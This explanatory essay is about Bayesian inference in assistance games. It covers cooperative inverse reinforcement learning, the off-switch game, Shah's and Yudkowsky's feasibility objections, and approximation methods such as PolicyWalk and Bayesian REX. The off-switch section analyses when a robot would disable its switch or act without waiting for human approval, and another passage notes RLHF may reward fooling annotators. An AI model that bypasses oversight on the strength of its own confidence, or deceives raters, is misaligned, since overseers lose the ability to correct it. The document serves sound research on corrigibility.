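# Bayesian Inference over Human Objectives: Is It Feasible, and Can Assistance Games Rely on It?

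## What does it mean for an AI to be uncertain about what people want?

An assistance game is a mathematical model in which a person and an AI system work toward the same objective, but only the person knows what it is. The AI system starts with a probability for each objective the person might have. As it watches the person act, it updates those probabilities by Bayesian inference, the standard rule in probability theory for revising beliefs on evidence. It then chooses actions to serve the person as well as it can, given the evidence so far.

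In most AI systems, by contrast, people write down an objective and the machine searches for the behaviour that scores best on it. Russell, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, calls this the standard model and argues that it breaks down outside the laboratory because people can seldom state their objectives completely and correctly. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives the textbook example of a vacuum robot that earns reward for cleaning up dirt, and whose best policy is to repeatedly dump the dirt out and clean it up again. Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, sees the same problem in recommendation systems that promote addictive or polarising content, where the software does well at the narrow thing its designers asked for. He argues that better software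 makes this worse, since people give capable systems more consequential work and capable systems are better at exploiting the gap between the stated objective and the intended one.

Russell's alternative is a machine whose only objective is to satisfy human preferences. It starts out uncertain what those preferences are and treats human behaviour as the ultimate evidence about them. AI researchers accepted in the 1980s that a system cannot be sure of the state of the world or the effects of its actions, but most of them went on treating the objective as certain. Russell writes that the reason for this is not at all clear.

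### The parts of the game

The formal idea has two sources. In *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014) modelled a helper that watches someone click through folders and offers shortcuts without knowing which folder the person wants. They called the model a hidden-goal Markov decision process. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues replaced the hidden goal with a hidden reward function, of which a goal is a special case, and made the human a player with her own strategy. They called this cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), though later authors mostly call it an "assistance game". Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring what reward someone is pursuing from their behaviour. On its own it is a poor way to build a helper, because a robot that infers that its owner wants coffee in the morning should fetch the coffee, not start wanting coffee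 itself.

The game consists of:

- a set of world states, s;
- two sets of actions, one for the human and one for the assistant;
- a transition rule, which gives the probability of the next state from the current state and both actions;
- a set of possible reward parameters, where each value θ stands for one candidate objective;
- a reward function R, which depends on the state, both actions and θ, and which pays both players the same amount;
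- a prior, the probability of each starting state and each θ, which both players know;
- a discount factor between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

θ is drawn at random from the prior, and only the human sees it, though the assistant's performance also depends on it. Both players then act in each turn, and a good pair of strategies makes the discounted sum of rewards high on average. In the original definition θ stays fixed, but *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi et al., 2026) lets it change from round to round. θ can be something other than a taste or a number. For a coding assistant, *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein et al., 2025) suggests that it could be the set of tests that the finished program should pass.

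The CIRL article illustrates this with a toy example in which a person needs paperclips and staples. She values a paperclip at θ, a number between 0 and 1, and a staple at 1 − θ. She moves first and makes two items in any mix. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. It does not know θ, and its only evidence is which two items she made.

### How this differs from a fixed reward and from RLHF

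With a fixed reward, the designer would set θ before the robot started. If the designer chose 0.9 and the true value was 0.1, the robot would make 90 paperclips no matter what it saw the person do.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method behind most general AI assistants, falls somewhere in between. Developers take a model already trained on a large body of text, fine-tune it on examples of good responses, and then ask people to judge its outputs, often by choosing the better of two. They fit a reward model to those judgements, a learned function that scores outputs in a person's place, and adjust the assistant to score highly on it. Deriving the objective from people's judgements is an improvement on writing it by hand. But during policy optimisation the reward model is again a fixed target, and it measures an annotator's approval.

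Laidlaw and colleagues make two criticisms of RLHF. First, annotators can be fooled, so training on their approval can reward an assistant for fooling them. Second, RLHF rewards single responses that are rated highly, which gives the assistant little reason to ask a clarifying question or hedge. In an assistance game, the reward depends on θ itself, so the assistant gains nothing by deceiving the person, and a question that clarifies what she wants can lead to enough reward later to justify asking it. These claims are about the solved game. In practice, an assistant still has to infer θ from what people do.

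### Updating on what a person does

Suppose the assistant sees the human take action a in state s. Bayes' rule then says:

P(θ | a, s) ∝ P(θ) × P(a | s, θ)

The left side is the posterior, the probability of objective θ after seeing the action. The first factor on the right is the prior. The second is the human model, which gives how likely a person with objective θ would be to do a in that situation. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the last step is to rescale the results to sum to one. After the next action, the posterior becomes the new prior and the calculation repeats. Fern and colleagues give the rule in this form and describe its effect as shifting weight toward the goals that make the observed action more likely.

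The human model has to come from somewhere. A common choice is Boltzmann rationality:

P(a | s, θ) ∝ exp(β × Q(s, a; θ))

Here Q is how well things go for a person with objective θ if she takes action a now and acts well afterwards. She is exponentially more likely to choose better actions, and β sets how reliably she does so. She chooses at random when β = 0, and chooses the best action almost every time when β is large (Lazarski and Fisac, 2026, *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*).

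We can illustrate an update with a simpler version of the stationery example, in which θ has only two possible values, 0.8 if she prefers paperclips and 0.2 if she prefers staples. The robot starts out 70% confident that she prefers staples. She then makes two paperclips. The three options (two paperclips, one of each, two staples) are worth 1.6, 1.0 and 0.4 to her if she prefers paperclips, and 0.4, 1.0 and 1.6 if she prefers staples.

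With β = 1, a paperclip-lover makes two paperclips with probability exp(1.6) / (exp(1.6) + exp(1.0) + exp(0.4)), or about 0.54. A staple-lover does so with probability about 0.16. Multiplying the prior by these probabilities gives 0.3 × 0.54 = 0.162 for paperclips and 0.7 × 0.16 = 0.114 for staples (using unrounded probabilities). Rescaling these to sum to 1 gives posteriors of 59% and 41%. Before she moved, the robot's best choice was to make 90 staples, with an expected value of 55.8. Now its best choice is to make 50 of each, with an expected value of 50, compared with 49.7 for 90 paperclips. If she made another pair of paperclips, the posterior for paperclips would rise to about 83%, and making 90 paperclips would clearly be the best choice.

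The answer depends a good deal on β:

| β | Chance of two paperclips if θ = 0.8 | Chance of two paperclips if θ = 0.2 | Posterior for θ = 0.8 | Robot's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 30% | 90 staples |
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.16 | 59% | 50 of each |
| 5 | 0.95 | 0.002 | 99.4% | 90 paperclips |

The prior and the observed action are the same in every row. The rows differ only in how reliable the robot assumes she is, which leads to three different decisions.

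A more reliable human does not always teach the robot more, as Lazarski and Fisac show with a block-building task. There are two candidate shapes. The next block must go at the side for the first shape, but for the second, an L, it can go at the side or on top equally well. The human puts it at the side. Even if the robot assumes she is perfectly rational, that move has probability 1 under the first shape and 1/2 under the L, so a robot that gave the first shape a 25% chance can raise it only to 40%, and it goes on to build the L. No value of β raises the first shape's probability above one half, because the human model assumes she acts as though the robot were not there.

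### From a game to a hidden-state problem

People do take account of who is watching. In the full stationery example, θ can be anything from 0 to 1. Suppose a person's θ is 0.49. Working alone, she should make two staples, which are worth 1.02 to her, rather than one of each item, which are worth 1.00. But a robot that sees two staples will make 90 more, worth 45.9, while a robot that sees one of each will make 50 of each, worth 50. By making one of each, she gives up 0.02 on her own work and gains 4.1 from the robot's. Under the best pair of strategies, she makes one of each whenever θ lies between 41/92 and 51/92, whereas someone who ignored the robot would do so only when θ was exactly one half. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect experienced users to teach, which ordinary inverse reinforcement learning does not account for.

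This makes the problem a game, in which each side's best strategy depends on the other's. Much of the practical work removes this difficulty by fixing the model of the human in advance.

In a Markov decision process, an agent sees the state of the world, acts, receives a reward, and moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on the old state and the action. In a partially observable one, a POMDP, part of the state is hidden and the agent has to infer it from what it observes. An assistance game becomes a POMDP once we fix the probability of each human action for every state and every θ. The assistant can then treat the human's behaviour as a random process that depends on θ. θ is the only hidden part of the state, and the assistant infers it from her actions. Laidlaw and colleagues call the result an assistance POMDP and credit the equivalence to a 2020 paper by Shah and others.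 Fern and colleagues picture a stack of ordinary decision problems, one per goal and all with the same states, with the assistant inside one of them but unable to see which.

The current state and the assistant's current posterior over θ contain everything from the history of play that the assistant needs to act well. The posterior will change, partly because of the assistant's own choices, so the value of every action depends on both what it achieves now and what the assistant may learn from the human's reply. Weighing the two is a large part of why POMDPs are hard to solve.

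Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the game also reduces to a POMDP when the human's policy isn't fixed. In their proof, a coordinator gives both players their strategies before the human learns θ, but they concede that nobody can program a real person to follow such a plan. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, later found a way to solve the game with less computation that also lets the human be less than rational. A fixed human model removes the need for a prior agreement but relies on an empirical assumption about how people behave.

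### The off-switch game

Uncertainty about the objective does not always change what a machine should do. If no further evidence can arrive, the assistant can average over the candidate objectives and act on the average as if it were the known objective. The stationery robot does this once the human has finished, maximising reward for its mean estimate of θ. Russell states that averaging is legitimate in such cases, and that the new model differs from the old one only because information about preferences keeps arriving while the machine runs.

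*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) presents a very small game between a robot and a human. The robot is considering an action whose value to the human is U. She knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot can act at once, which bypasses her oversight, or switch itself off, which has a value of 0. It can also announce the action and wait for her to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

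Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting at once yields 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average, and switching off yields 0. If the robot waits, the human permits the action when it is worth +10 and stops it when it is worth −20, so the average is 0.6 × 10 = 6. Waiting has the highest average value, so the robot has no reason to disable its off switch.

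Make the robot more confident and the gain from waiting falls away:

| Chance that the action is good | Act at once | Switch off | Let the human decide | Gain over the next best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −2 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 7 | 0 | 9 | 2 |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 0 | 9.9 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

If p is the chance that the action is good, the expected gain from waiting for the human is the smaller of 10p and 20(1 − p). The first is the expected benefit when the human permits a good action that the robot would otherwise have dropped, and the second is the expected harm she prevents by stopping a bad one. The gain peaks at p = 2/3, where the robot is indifferent between acting and switching off, and is zero when p is 0 or 1. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that, with a rational human, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever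 the robot gives some probability both to the action being good and to its being bad. They compare this to the theorem that free information never has negative expected value to a rational decision-maker. Their plots for bell-shaped beliefs also show the incentive to wait falling to zero as the spread of the belief does.

The benefit of waiting comes entirely from the link between the human's choice and U. If she chose by coin toss, waiting would yield −1 at p = 0.6, which is worse than switching off, and 3.5 at p = 0.9, which is half of what the robot gets by acting. People fall somewhere between a coin toss and perfect judgment. Suppose she makes the wrong call a fixed share of the time, whether U is positive or negative, and the robot knows her error rate. Then at p = 0.6 waiting is still the best option as long as she errs less than about 43% of the time. The limit falls to about 18%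 at p = 0.9 and 2% at p = 0.99, so a robot that is nearly certain the action is good will defer only if the human almost never errs. This is sometimes desirable. The same authors point out that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch.

So the result requires a correct prior and a human who is rational, or close to it, and knows whether the action is good for her. A robot that gives the −20 outcome zero probability expects no benefit from waiting, however wrong it is. Designers cannot fix this by making the robot doubt everything. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched that of the true Bayesian posterior, and extra doubt reduced that value more when the robot had more actions to choose among.

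Other simplifications are less obvious. The payoff table includes no penalty for waiting, whereas a real person has limited patience for requests. The game lasts one round, and the human's decision is the only evidence about U. *The Off-Switch Game* acknowledges that if other evidence were available, a robot might disable the switch, learn what it needs elsewhere and decide for itself. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the mathematics to arbitrary beliefs and arbitrary patterns of human error, arguing that normal distributions and Boltzmann choice are typically unrealistic.

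### What the design requires

Building such an assistant still requires computing the posterior, acting well on it, and having the right human model. With a short list of goals, computing the posterior takes a few multiplications per observed action, and Fern and colleagues reasonably called it straightforward. But the house-building game that Laidlaw and colleagues set in Minecraft has more than 10^400 possible goals, and critics doubt that anyone can do the computation for the full range of human objectives before dangerous systems arrive. Acting well on the posterior means planning over everything the assistant might yet learn, and Lazarski and Fisac report that most researchers consider this intractable in general. More computing power won't correct a wrong human model, so a robot with the wrong β can apply Bayes' rule correctly and still make 90 of the wrong thing.

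## What exactly is the claim that this cannot be done in time?

Rohin Shah stated this doubt most clearly, in a short note he wrote in 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT. He did his doctorate at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), the group that Russell founded at Berkeley, and he thinks well of assistance games as a framework. He explained that he did not work on them because algorithms of this kind rely on explicit probability distributions over high-dimensional reward spaces, which researchers lack great techniques for handling. He expected that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work, would probably arrive before those techniques did.

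With the unstated steps filled in, the argument runs:

1. To play an assistance game, an AI system must keep an explicit probability distribution over reward parameters and update it on what people do.
2. It takes a great many parameters to describe what real people want, so the distribution covers a high-dimensional space.
3. Nobody has good techniques for working with explicit distributions over spaces like that.
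4. Developers will probably build AGI before anyone finds such techniques, because the methods that make AI more capable don't depend on them.
5. So the first AGI will probably not work by solving an assistance game, and a researcher who wants to make it safe has reason to work on something else.

"Explicit" means that the probabilities can be read directly. In the stationery example, the robot stores a probability for each candidate objective, and an engineer could print and check them. "High-dimensional" means that it takes many separate quantities to describe an objective. The stationery example has only one. With 20 quantities and only ten possible values for each, the robot would have to track 10^20 candidates.

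Someone who rejects the conclusion has to reject one of the steps. Perhaps an AI system can be usefully uncertain about objectives without storing the probabilities anywhere an engineer could find them. Experiments on language models could partly test this. Perhaps instead the techniques are better than Shah thought, as Laidlaw and colleagues believe. They offer AssistanceZero, their extension of the game-playing program AlphaZero, as evidence that assistance games are tractable in complex environments.

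### What kind of objection this is

Shah wrote that his point had more to do with what he expects to drive AGI capabilities than with any fundamental safety problem in the assistance-game framework. He said he would be excited to push assistance games forward if AGI looked likely to come from explicit hierarchical planning or search. He did not claim that the inference is impossible, or that an assistance game would be unsafe if someone solved it.

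Shah's other main worry was that a slightly wrong human model might lead to a badly wrong objective. But he added that if this were the only objection, he would still want a large fraction of the field to work on assistance games while others looked for approaches with more room for error. His conclusion therefore depends on his forecast of AGI. A reader who expects AGI to come later, or from a different kind of system, could accept everything else he says about the framework and still conclude that it is worth working on.

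Critics have sometimes taken Shah to say more than this. In 2023 one cited him to support the claim that assistance games are mostly irrelevant to modern deep learning, and Shah replied that this was not his view. He divides the alignment problem into the question of what an AI system should do and the question of how to get it to do that. Assistance games are an answer to the first question, and deep learning is a way of getting a system to do something, so the two are compatible. Shah had also worked with CHAI colleagues on solving assistance games by deep reinforcement learning. He considers how to get a system to do what we want the more pressing question, so he was content for people to count him as mildly against further work on assistance games.

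### Nobody chooses the learned program

Shah has a second argument, which would stand even if someone invented an excellent inference algorithm tomorrow. It concerns what deep learning produces.

To train a neural network, an engineer writes a loss function that scores the network's behaviour. The network starts out behaving more or less at random, and gradient descent repeatedly adjusts its internal numbers in whatever direction improves the score. Shah describes this as a search over programs for one that performs well. The engineer writes the search but not the program it finds, which is where the intelligent behaviour comes from. If the safety of an assistance game comes from reasoning about what people want under uncertainty, then the learned program has to reason that way. But training constrains only what the program does on the training inputs. Many programs would behave the same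 way on those inputs, and only some of them keep track of uncertainty about human objectives.

The stationery game shows how easily this can happen. When both players use their best strategies, the robot needs only three rules: it answers two paperclips with 90 paperclips, two staples with 90 staples, and one of each with 50 of each. A network could get a perfect score by storing those rules and contain nothing that corresponds to θ. Another network could get the same score by computing the posterior each time and choosing the best action. An engineer could not tell the two apart from their scores alone.

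Now suppose the staple machine is broken one day and the robot can see this. The person makes two paperclips because she can't make anything else. Every value of θ predicts this equally well, so the posterior is the same as the prior. If the prior is uniform, the best choice is 50 of each, worth 50 on average. The network that computes the posterior makes that choice if its human model covers broken machines. The network with the three stored lines makes 90 paperclips, worth 45 on average. The engineer could add broken machines to the training data, but she would also have to think of every other unusual situation.

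The two arguments require different remedies. A better way to compute posteriors would answer Shah's forecast about techniques, but it would not help with the learned program unless engineers built the computation into the system as a separate part and made the system's actions depend on it. A reliable way to read what a network is computing would help with the learned program even if nobody could do the inference by hand.

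But this second argument also applies to any other safety proposal that depends on how a trained system reasons and not just on how it behaves in training. Shah acknowledges something close to this when he says that people who try to solve the problem rediscover many of the directions that other alignment researchers pursue. The argument is therefore a weak reason to prefer those directions, but it is a good reason to doubt that writing down the right game determines much about the trained system.

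### Yudkowsky and Russell on whether anyone knows how

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) went further than Shah. The blogger Scott Alexander set out Yudkowsky's position in *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (October 2022), then printed a short exchange between Yudkowsky and Russell. Part of the exchange concerned whether such a system would let people switch it off, a separate question from whether anyone could build one.

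Alexander begins with a case in which inverse reinforcement learning worked. Researchers wrote a model of helicopter flight with a few free parameters and decided what each one stood for. They then used a skilled pilot's flights to find the parameters' values, after which the computer could fly the helicopter itself. Modern AI systems, however, learn by gradient descent, and Alexander sees no natural place in that process to insert an instruction to be uncertain about what people want. As he explains MIRI's view, the problem would arise even for a simple idea, because nobody knows how to translate any idea into terms that a trained network will adopt as its goal.

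Yudkowsky makes a much broader claim than Shah, who says that researchers lack techniques for one kind of mathematical object. Yudkowsky says that they can't reliably give a trained system even a simple objective about the outside world. His example is an AI meant to make staples if snow is purple and paperclips otherwise. With that objective, it would eventually look at some snow, see that it is white, and make paperclips from then on. "We do not know how to tell the AI this," he writes. If he is right, a fixed objective is as hard to install as an uncertain one, so assistance games have no special disadvantage.

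Russell replied that the claim is true only of systems built entirely by deep learning. Future systems might combine deep learning with parts that people program, because the combination works better or because designers want it for safety. He pointed out that AlphaZero and programs like it "ARE old-fashioned search-tree players". AlphaZero, which DeepMind built to play Go, chess and shogi, has a neural network that suggests moves and estimates who is winning. But its programmers chose to make it plan, by writing a search procedure that looks ahead through possible sequences of moves, and they chose its goal, by writing the rule for what counts as a win.

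Yudkowsky accepted the point ("Fair enough") and then separated two difficulties. The first is whether the method would keep working as systems get closer to general intelligence. MuZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaZero, seems to pursue its goal faithfully in situations like those it trained on, but nobody knows whether that would still hold for a system able to build other AI systems. The second is defining a goal in the real world. A game's goal is easy to define because programmers know everything about the game. They can also write a loss function that rewards a certain kind of webcam image, but they don't know how to make the system care about the actual paperclips in front of the webcam. He allowed that people might train such a system by judging what is and isn't a paperclip, provided that it could learn from few enough examples, that it couldn't fool or overpower the judges, and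 that the real situations it later faced were enough like its training. Even then, he said, people wouldn't know what the system was pursuing as clearly as programmers know what a search program they wrote is searching for.

Russell is right that engineers can program a system to search explicitly for a goal, and in principle they can also program it to search under an explicit posterior. But Yudkowsky's webcam example raises a problem that comes before the posterior. The reward function in an assistance game depends on the state of the world, and in the stationery game the designers list paperclips and staples as parts of that state. A robot that learned its own representation of the world from camera images would have no such list. Its designers would have to find the part of that representation that corresponds to a paperclip before they could write down candidate objectives and assign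 probabilities to them.

Developers have made some progress on this since 2022. People now ask AI assistants in ordinary language to do things involving real objects, files and accounts, and the assistants often do them. That counts against the flat claim that nobody can tell an AI to do such things. It is weaker evidence about what goal the system would pursue in unfamiliar circumstances, which worries both Yudkowsky and Shah.

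Russell and Shah disagree less than their exchange suggests. Both think assistance games fit naturally with AI that uses explicit search or planning. Russell thought future AI might well include such methods, whereas Shah expected scaled-up deep learning to produce advanced AI first.

### How far practice has already moved

One might also doubt the whole programme because it requires AI developers to stop using fixed objectives, a practice that *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) traces to the beginning of the field. Getting thousands of engineers to work differently seems unlikely.

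Shah observed in 2023 that much of this had already happened. RLHF had dramatically changed the practice of writing reward functions by hand, and CHAI researchers had done a lot of the early work on RLHF. Shah also noted that ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Bard all took the form of assistants. He counted that as a successful prediction for the assistance-games programme, though he doubted that CHAI's work on the formal games had done much to cause it.

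But RLHF used a single reward model and left out the posterior over objectives, the part that Shah considers infeasible. Developers adopted the part of Russell's proposal that their existing methods could handle, as one would expect if Shah is right about step 4. Russell did not see the rise of language models as a victory either. In 2024, he said that training them to imitate human beings was even worse than trying to write objectives down, according to *AI Governance Day*, a report from the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications.

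### Has the capability come first?

Russell shares the worry about timing. In the same ITU report he calls himself "cautiously optimistic" but describes a race between working out how to control AI and how to produce AGI. By late 2026 there is a good deal of evidence about the progress of one of these efforts.

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of task that a model can complete half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) gives 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released by OpenAI in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. It puts the doubling time at 89 days since 2024, compared with about 196 days since 2019. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (METR, May 2026) gives 16 hours or more for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which is at least eight doublings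 from GPT-4 in about three years.

These numbers are approximate. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (March 2026) reported a correction that lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. At a doubling time of 89 days, that is at most about a month of progress, so it hardly affects the trend. The bigger limitation is that METR considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Also, a model that succeeds half the time on a long task is still not reliable enough for people to leave it to do the job.

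OpenAI's safety ratings are a more direct measure of danger. OpenAI first treated a model as "High" in cyber capability, as a precaution, in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (February 2026). About seven months later, in *Path to Astra* (September 2026), it named GPT-6 Astra its first model at the next level, "Critical". OpenAI is assessing its own product, but it has little to gain from overstating a danger that obliges it to restrict access.

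These models came from scaling up deep learning, as Shah expected, not from explicit planning over a distribution of human objectives. His view of what drives capabilities has held up well, but whether his prediction about timing has come true depends on which capability we mean.

Shah wrote about AGI, which people define very differently. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The experts' median answer was 2050, assuming it happens before 2100. By that definition, researchers may have more than twenty years to develop the inference techniques, but they have no time left if the capability that matters is the one OpenAI rates as Critical in cybersecurity.

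However, the cyber threshold fits the argument badly. Much of the danger is that someone will use the model to break into computers, and an assistant that inferred its user's objectives perfectly would be very good at helping them. Alexander makes a similar point in an aside, noting that it would take more work to get an AI to refuse when its owner orders a murder. It therefore makes little difference to this danger whether better inference about the user comes before or after a model that crosses the threshold.

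Shah's argument is strongest for systems that cause damage because their own objectives are mistaken. Such a system works unsupervised for long stretches and acts on a wrong guess about what people want before anyone notices. At the extreme, people can no longer stop it. METR's time horizons are more relevant here than OpenAI's rating, because sixteen hours of skilled work is a lot to base on a wrong guess. But this danger grows gradually, as developers hand over longer tasks and check them less. There may be no single deadline for the inference techniques, and a partial technique could be useful for some systems even if it came too late for others.

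Progress in AI can also bring forward both of the dates that the timing premise compares. AI systems that do research could help develop the missing techniques. Shah suggested something like this for the human model. Ideally, he said, people would work out how they were getting AGI capabilities, then use those capabilities to build a good human model while they could still turn the system off. Under that plan the capability comes first, and until the model is built, safety depends on people's ability to stop the system, not on the system's inferences about what they want.

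## How can a distribution over objectives be computed, and what do the approximations lose?

The most direct method is to list every candidate objective and apply Bayes' rule to the list, as in the stationery example. The answer is exact, but the list gets long quickly. Suppose the designer of a delivery robot describes objectives by ten features, such as speed, noise and distance from pedestrians, and allows ten levels of importance for each. That gives 10^10 candidates.

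Ten billion probabilities fit in about 80 gigabytes of memory, so storage is manageable. The main difficulty is computing the human model. Boltzmann rationality requires Q, the value of each action to the person. To find Q for a candidate objective, the robot has to work out the best behaviour for someone with that objective, so it must solve a separate planning problem for every candidate. At one second per problem, a single processor would need about 317 years. A thousand processors would finish in about four months, and the robot could reuse the results for later observations in the same environment. But an eleventh feature would multiply the work by ten again, and realistic planning problems often take much longer than a second.

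Most of that computation would go to objectives that the person's first few actions make very improbable. The obvious way to reduce it is to focus on the probable ones.

### A random walk through objectives

Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, do this with a random walk. In their setting, an objective is a list of rewards, one for each state of the world, and the evidence is a record of what an expert did in various states. Their algorithm, PolicyWalk, runs as follows:

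1. Pick a reward list at random and find the best policy for it.
2. Pick a neighbouring list at random, a small step away.
3. Work out how probable the new list is relative to the current one, given the prior and the expert's actions.
4. If the new list is more probable, move to it. If it is less probable, move with a probability equal to the ratio.
5. Record the current list and go back to step 2.

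This is a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), in which each sample depends only on the one before. Over a long run, the share of time that the walk spends at each objective approaches its posterior probability. In the two-objective stationery example, after the person has made two paperclips, "prefers staples" is 0.70 times as probable as "prefers paperclips". The walk therefore moves from paperclips to staples 70% of the time and always moves back from staples. It spends 59% of its time on paperclips, which matches the result from Bayes' rule. Because step 3 uses only a ratio, this method avoids calculating the total by which Bayes' rule rescales the results, which is hard to compute when there are too many candidates to list.

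PolicyWalk still requires planning, but less of it. For a fixed policy, Q is a linear function of the rewards, so the algorithm can quickly check whether the old policy is still the best one after a step. If it isn't, a few rounds of policy improvement are usually enough to fix it. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) further reduces the computation per step by sampling Q-values instead of rewards. This avoids the planning needed to compute Q-values from a reward, because recovering the reward from Q-values takes only a short calculation. The method scales better than PolicyWalk and works in continuous spaces.

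The main weakness of a random walk is that nobody can be sure when it has run for long enough. Ramachandran and Amir prove that, with a uniform prior over bounded rewards, the number of steps needed grows only with about the square of the number of states. However, their proof requires the bound on rewards to shrink as states are added. They consider this harmless because rescaling the rewards leaves the best policy unchanged. But if the expert's assumed reliability stays the same, smaller rewards also make the evidence weaker. Under the proof's conditions, the evidence can make one reward list at most a fixed number of times as probable as another, so the walk can move easily among them. With stronger evidence, the posterior can have several separate peaks, and a walk can stay around one for its whole run and never reach the others.

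Ramachandran and Amir tested the method on simulated experts in random problems with 10 to 1,000 states. It recovered rewards and policies better than an earlier algorithm that returns a single answer. For a 16-state problem, they also compared their samples with rewards that had produced the same behaviour, and found the two sets very close. This comparison is the right test of a posterior, but it gets much harder to run as the problem grows.

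### A hard sum inside the human model

People also give evidence about their objectives when they write a reward function. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an imaginary engineer, Alice, who rewards a robot for reaching a target and staying off the grass. Her test environment has no lava, so she never thinks about it. If the robot later comes across lava and takes her reward literally, it may drive in.

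Their alternative is to treat the written reward, or proxy, as an observation about what Alice wants. They assume that she is more likely to write a proxy if it leads to good behaviour in the environment where she tested it:

P(proxy | true objective) ∝ exp(β × true value of the behaviour that the proxy produces in testing)

A reward function that penalised lava would have produced the same behaviour in testing as the one the designer wrote. The posterior therefore leaves the value of lava uncertain, and a cautious robot can drive around the lava.

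To turn this formula into a probability, the robot has to divide by a sum over every proxy that Alice could have written, and each term requires planning. The sum also depends on the true objective under consideration, so it doesn't cancel when a random walk compares two objectives. Statisticians call such a problem doubly intractable, because Bayes' rule already contains one hard sum and the human model adds another. *Reward Learning with Intractable Normalizing Functions* (2023) describes the same difficulty for robots that learn from human movements, where the sum runs over everything the person could have done. It finds that earlier work ignored the sum, estimated it from a sample, or replaced it with its largest term.

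Ignoring the sum can change the answer completely. Suppose the stationery example, with β = 1, includes a third type of person who values every item at 1, and all three types are equally probable at the start. The person then makes two paperclips. The third type would do that a third of the time, since all three options are worth the same to her. A paperclip-lover would do it 54% of the time, so the evidence should favour the paperclip-lover.

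| Treatment of the sum | Prefers paperclips | Likes everything | Prefers staples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 52% | 32% | 16% |
| Ignored | 36% | 53% | 11% |
| Largest term only | 43% | 43% | 13% |

Without the sum over the expert's possible actions, the robot favours whichever objective gives high rewards for everything. Ramachandran and Amir's formula has this flaw because it treats that sum as a constant, even though it varies with the reward. The sum is easy to restore when there are only a few actions, unlike the sum over all possible reward functions.

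Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. In one, the robot solves the planning problem for a random sample of proxies and adds up the results. In the other, it treats Alice's proxy as a set of demonstrations, with a larger β counting as more demonstrations, and runs ordinary inverse reinforcement learning on them. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) makes the sum smaller by asking the designer to choose from a short list of proxies. It also stores the behaviour each proxy produces, so the robot can reuse it for every candidate objective.

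In small grid worlds where the robot could identify each type of terrain, both approximations reliably kept it out of the lava. They also worked well when the robot received only 50 raw numbers per square and Alice's reward was a linear function of those numbers. Results were worse when a classifier labelled each square as dirt, grass or target before the inference began, because it could label lava as a target. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues name planning as the bottleneck and warn that the method can't be expected to work unless the prior includes a reasonable approximation to the true reward.

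### Asking for preferences removes the planning

Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, avoid the planning problem by changing the evidence. Their algorithm, Bayesian REX, learns from rankings of whole demonstrations. If β sets how reliable the rankings are, the probability that demonstration B ranks above demonstration A is:

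P(B above A) = exp(β × reward of B) / (exp(β × reward of A) + exp(β × reward of B))

To compute the likelihood of a preference between two existing recordings, the algorithm only has to add up each recording's reward under a candidate objective. This doesn't require knowing the best behaviour, and the likelihood's denominator has just two terms.

That still leaves the reward function, which for a video game is a neural network that reads the screen. Brown and colleagues first train the network on the rankings and on side tasks, such as predicting the next frame or how much time separates two frames. Then they freeze everything except the last layer. The frozen part turns each screen into 64 numbers, and a candidate objective is a set of 64 weights on them. This is a Bayesian last-layer method, since only the last layer gets a posterior.

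Because the features never change, the computer can add them up once for each demonstration and store the totals. With 12 demonstrations, finding the rewards under a new candidate takes only 768 multiplications. Brown and colleagues drew 100,000 samples in about five minutes on a laptop. They report that a single sample from standard Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning would take more than ten hours of training on a graphics processor, at which rate 100,000 samples would take over a century.

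The samples were good enough that an agent trained on the inferred reward beat the best demonstration in all five Atari games tested. However, the rankings came from the hidden game score, so they were more accurate than a person's would be.

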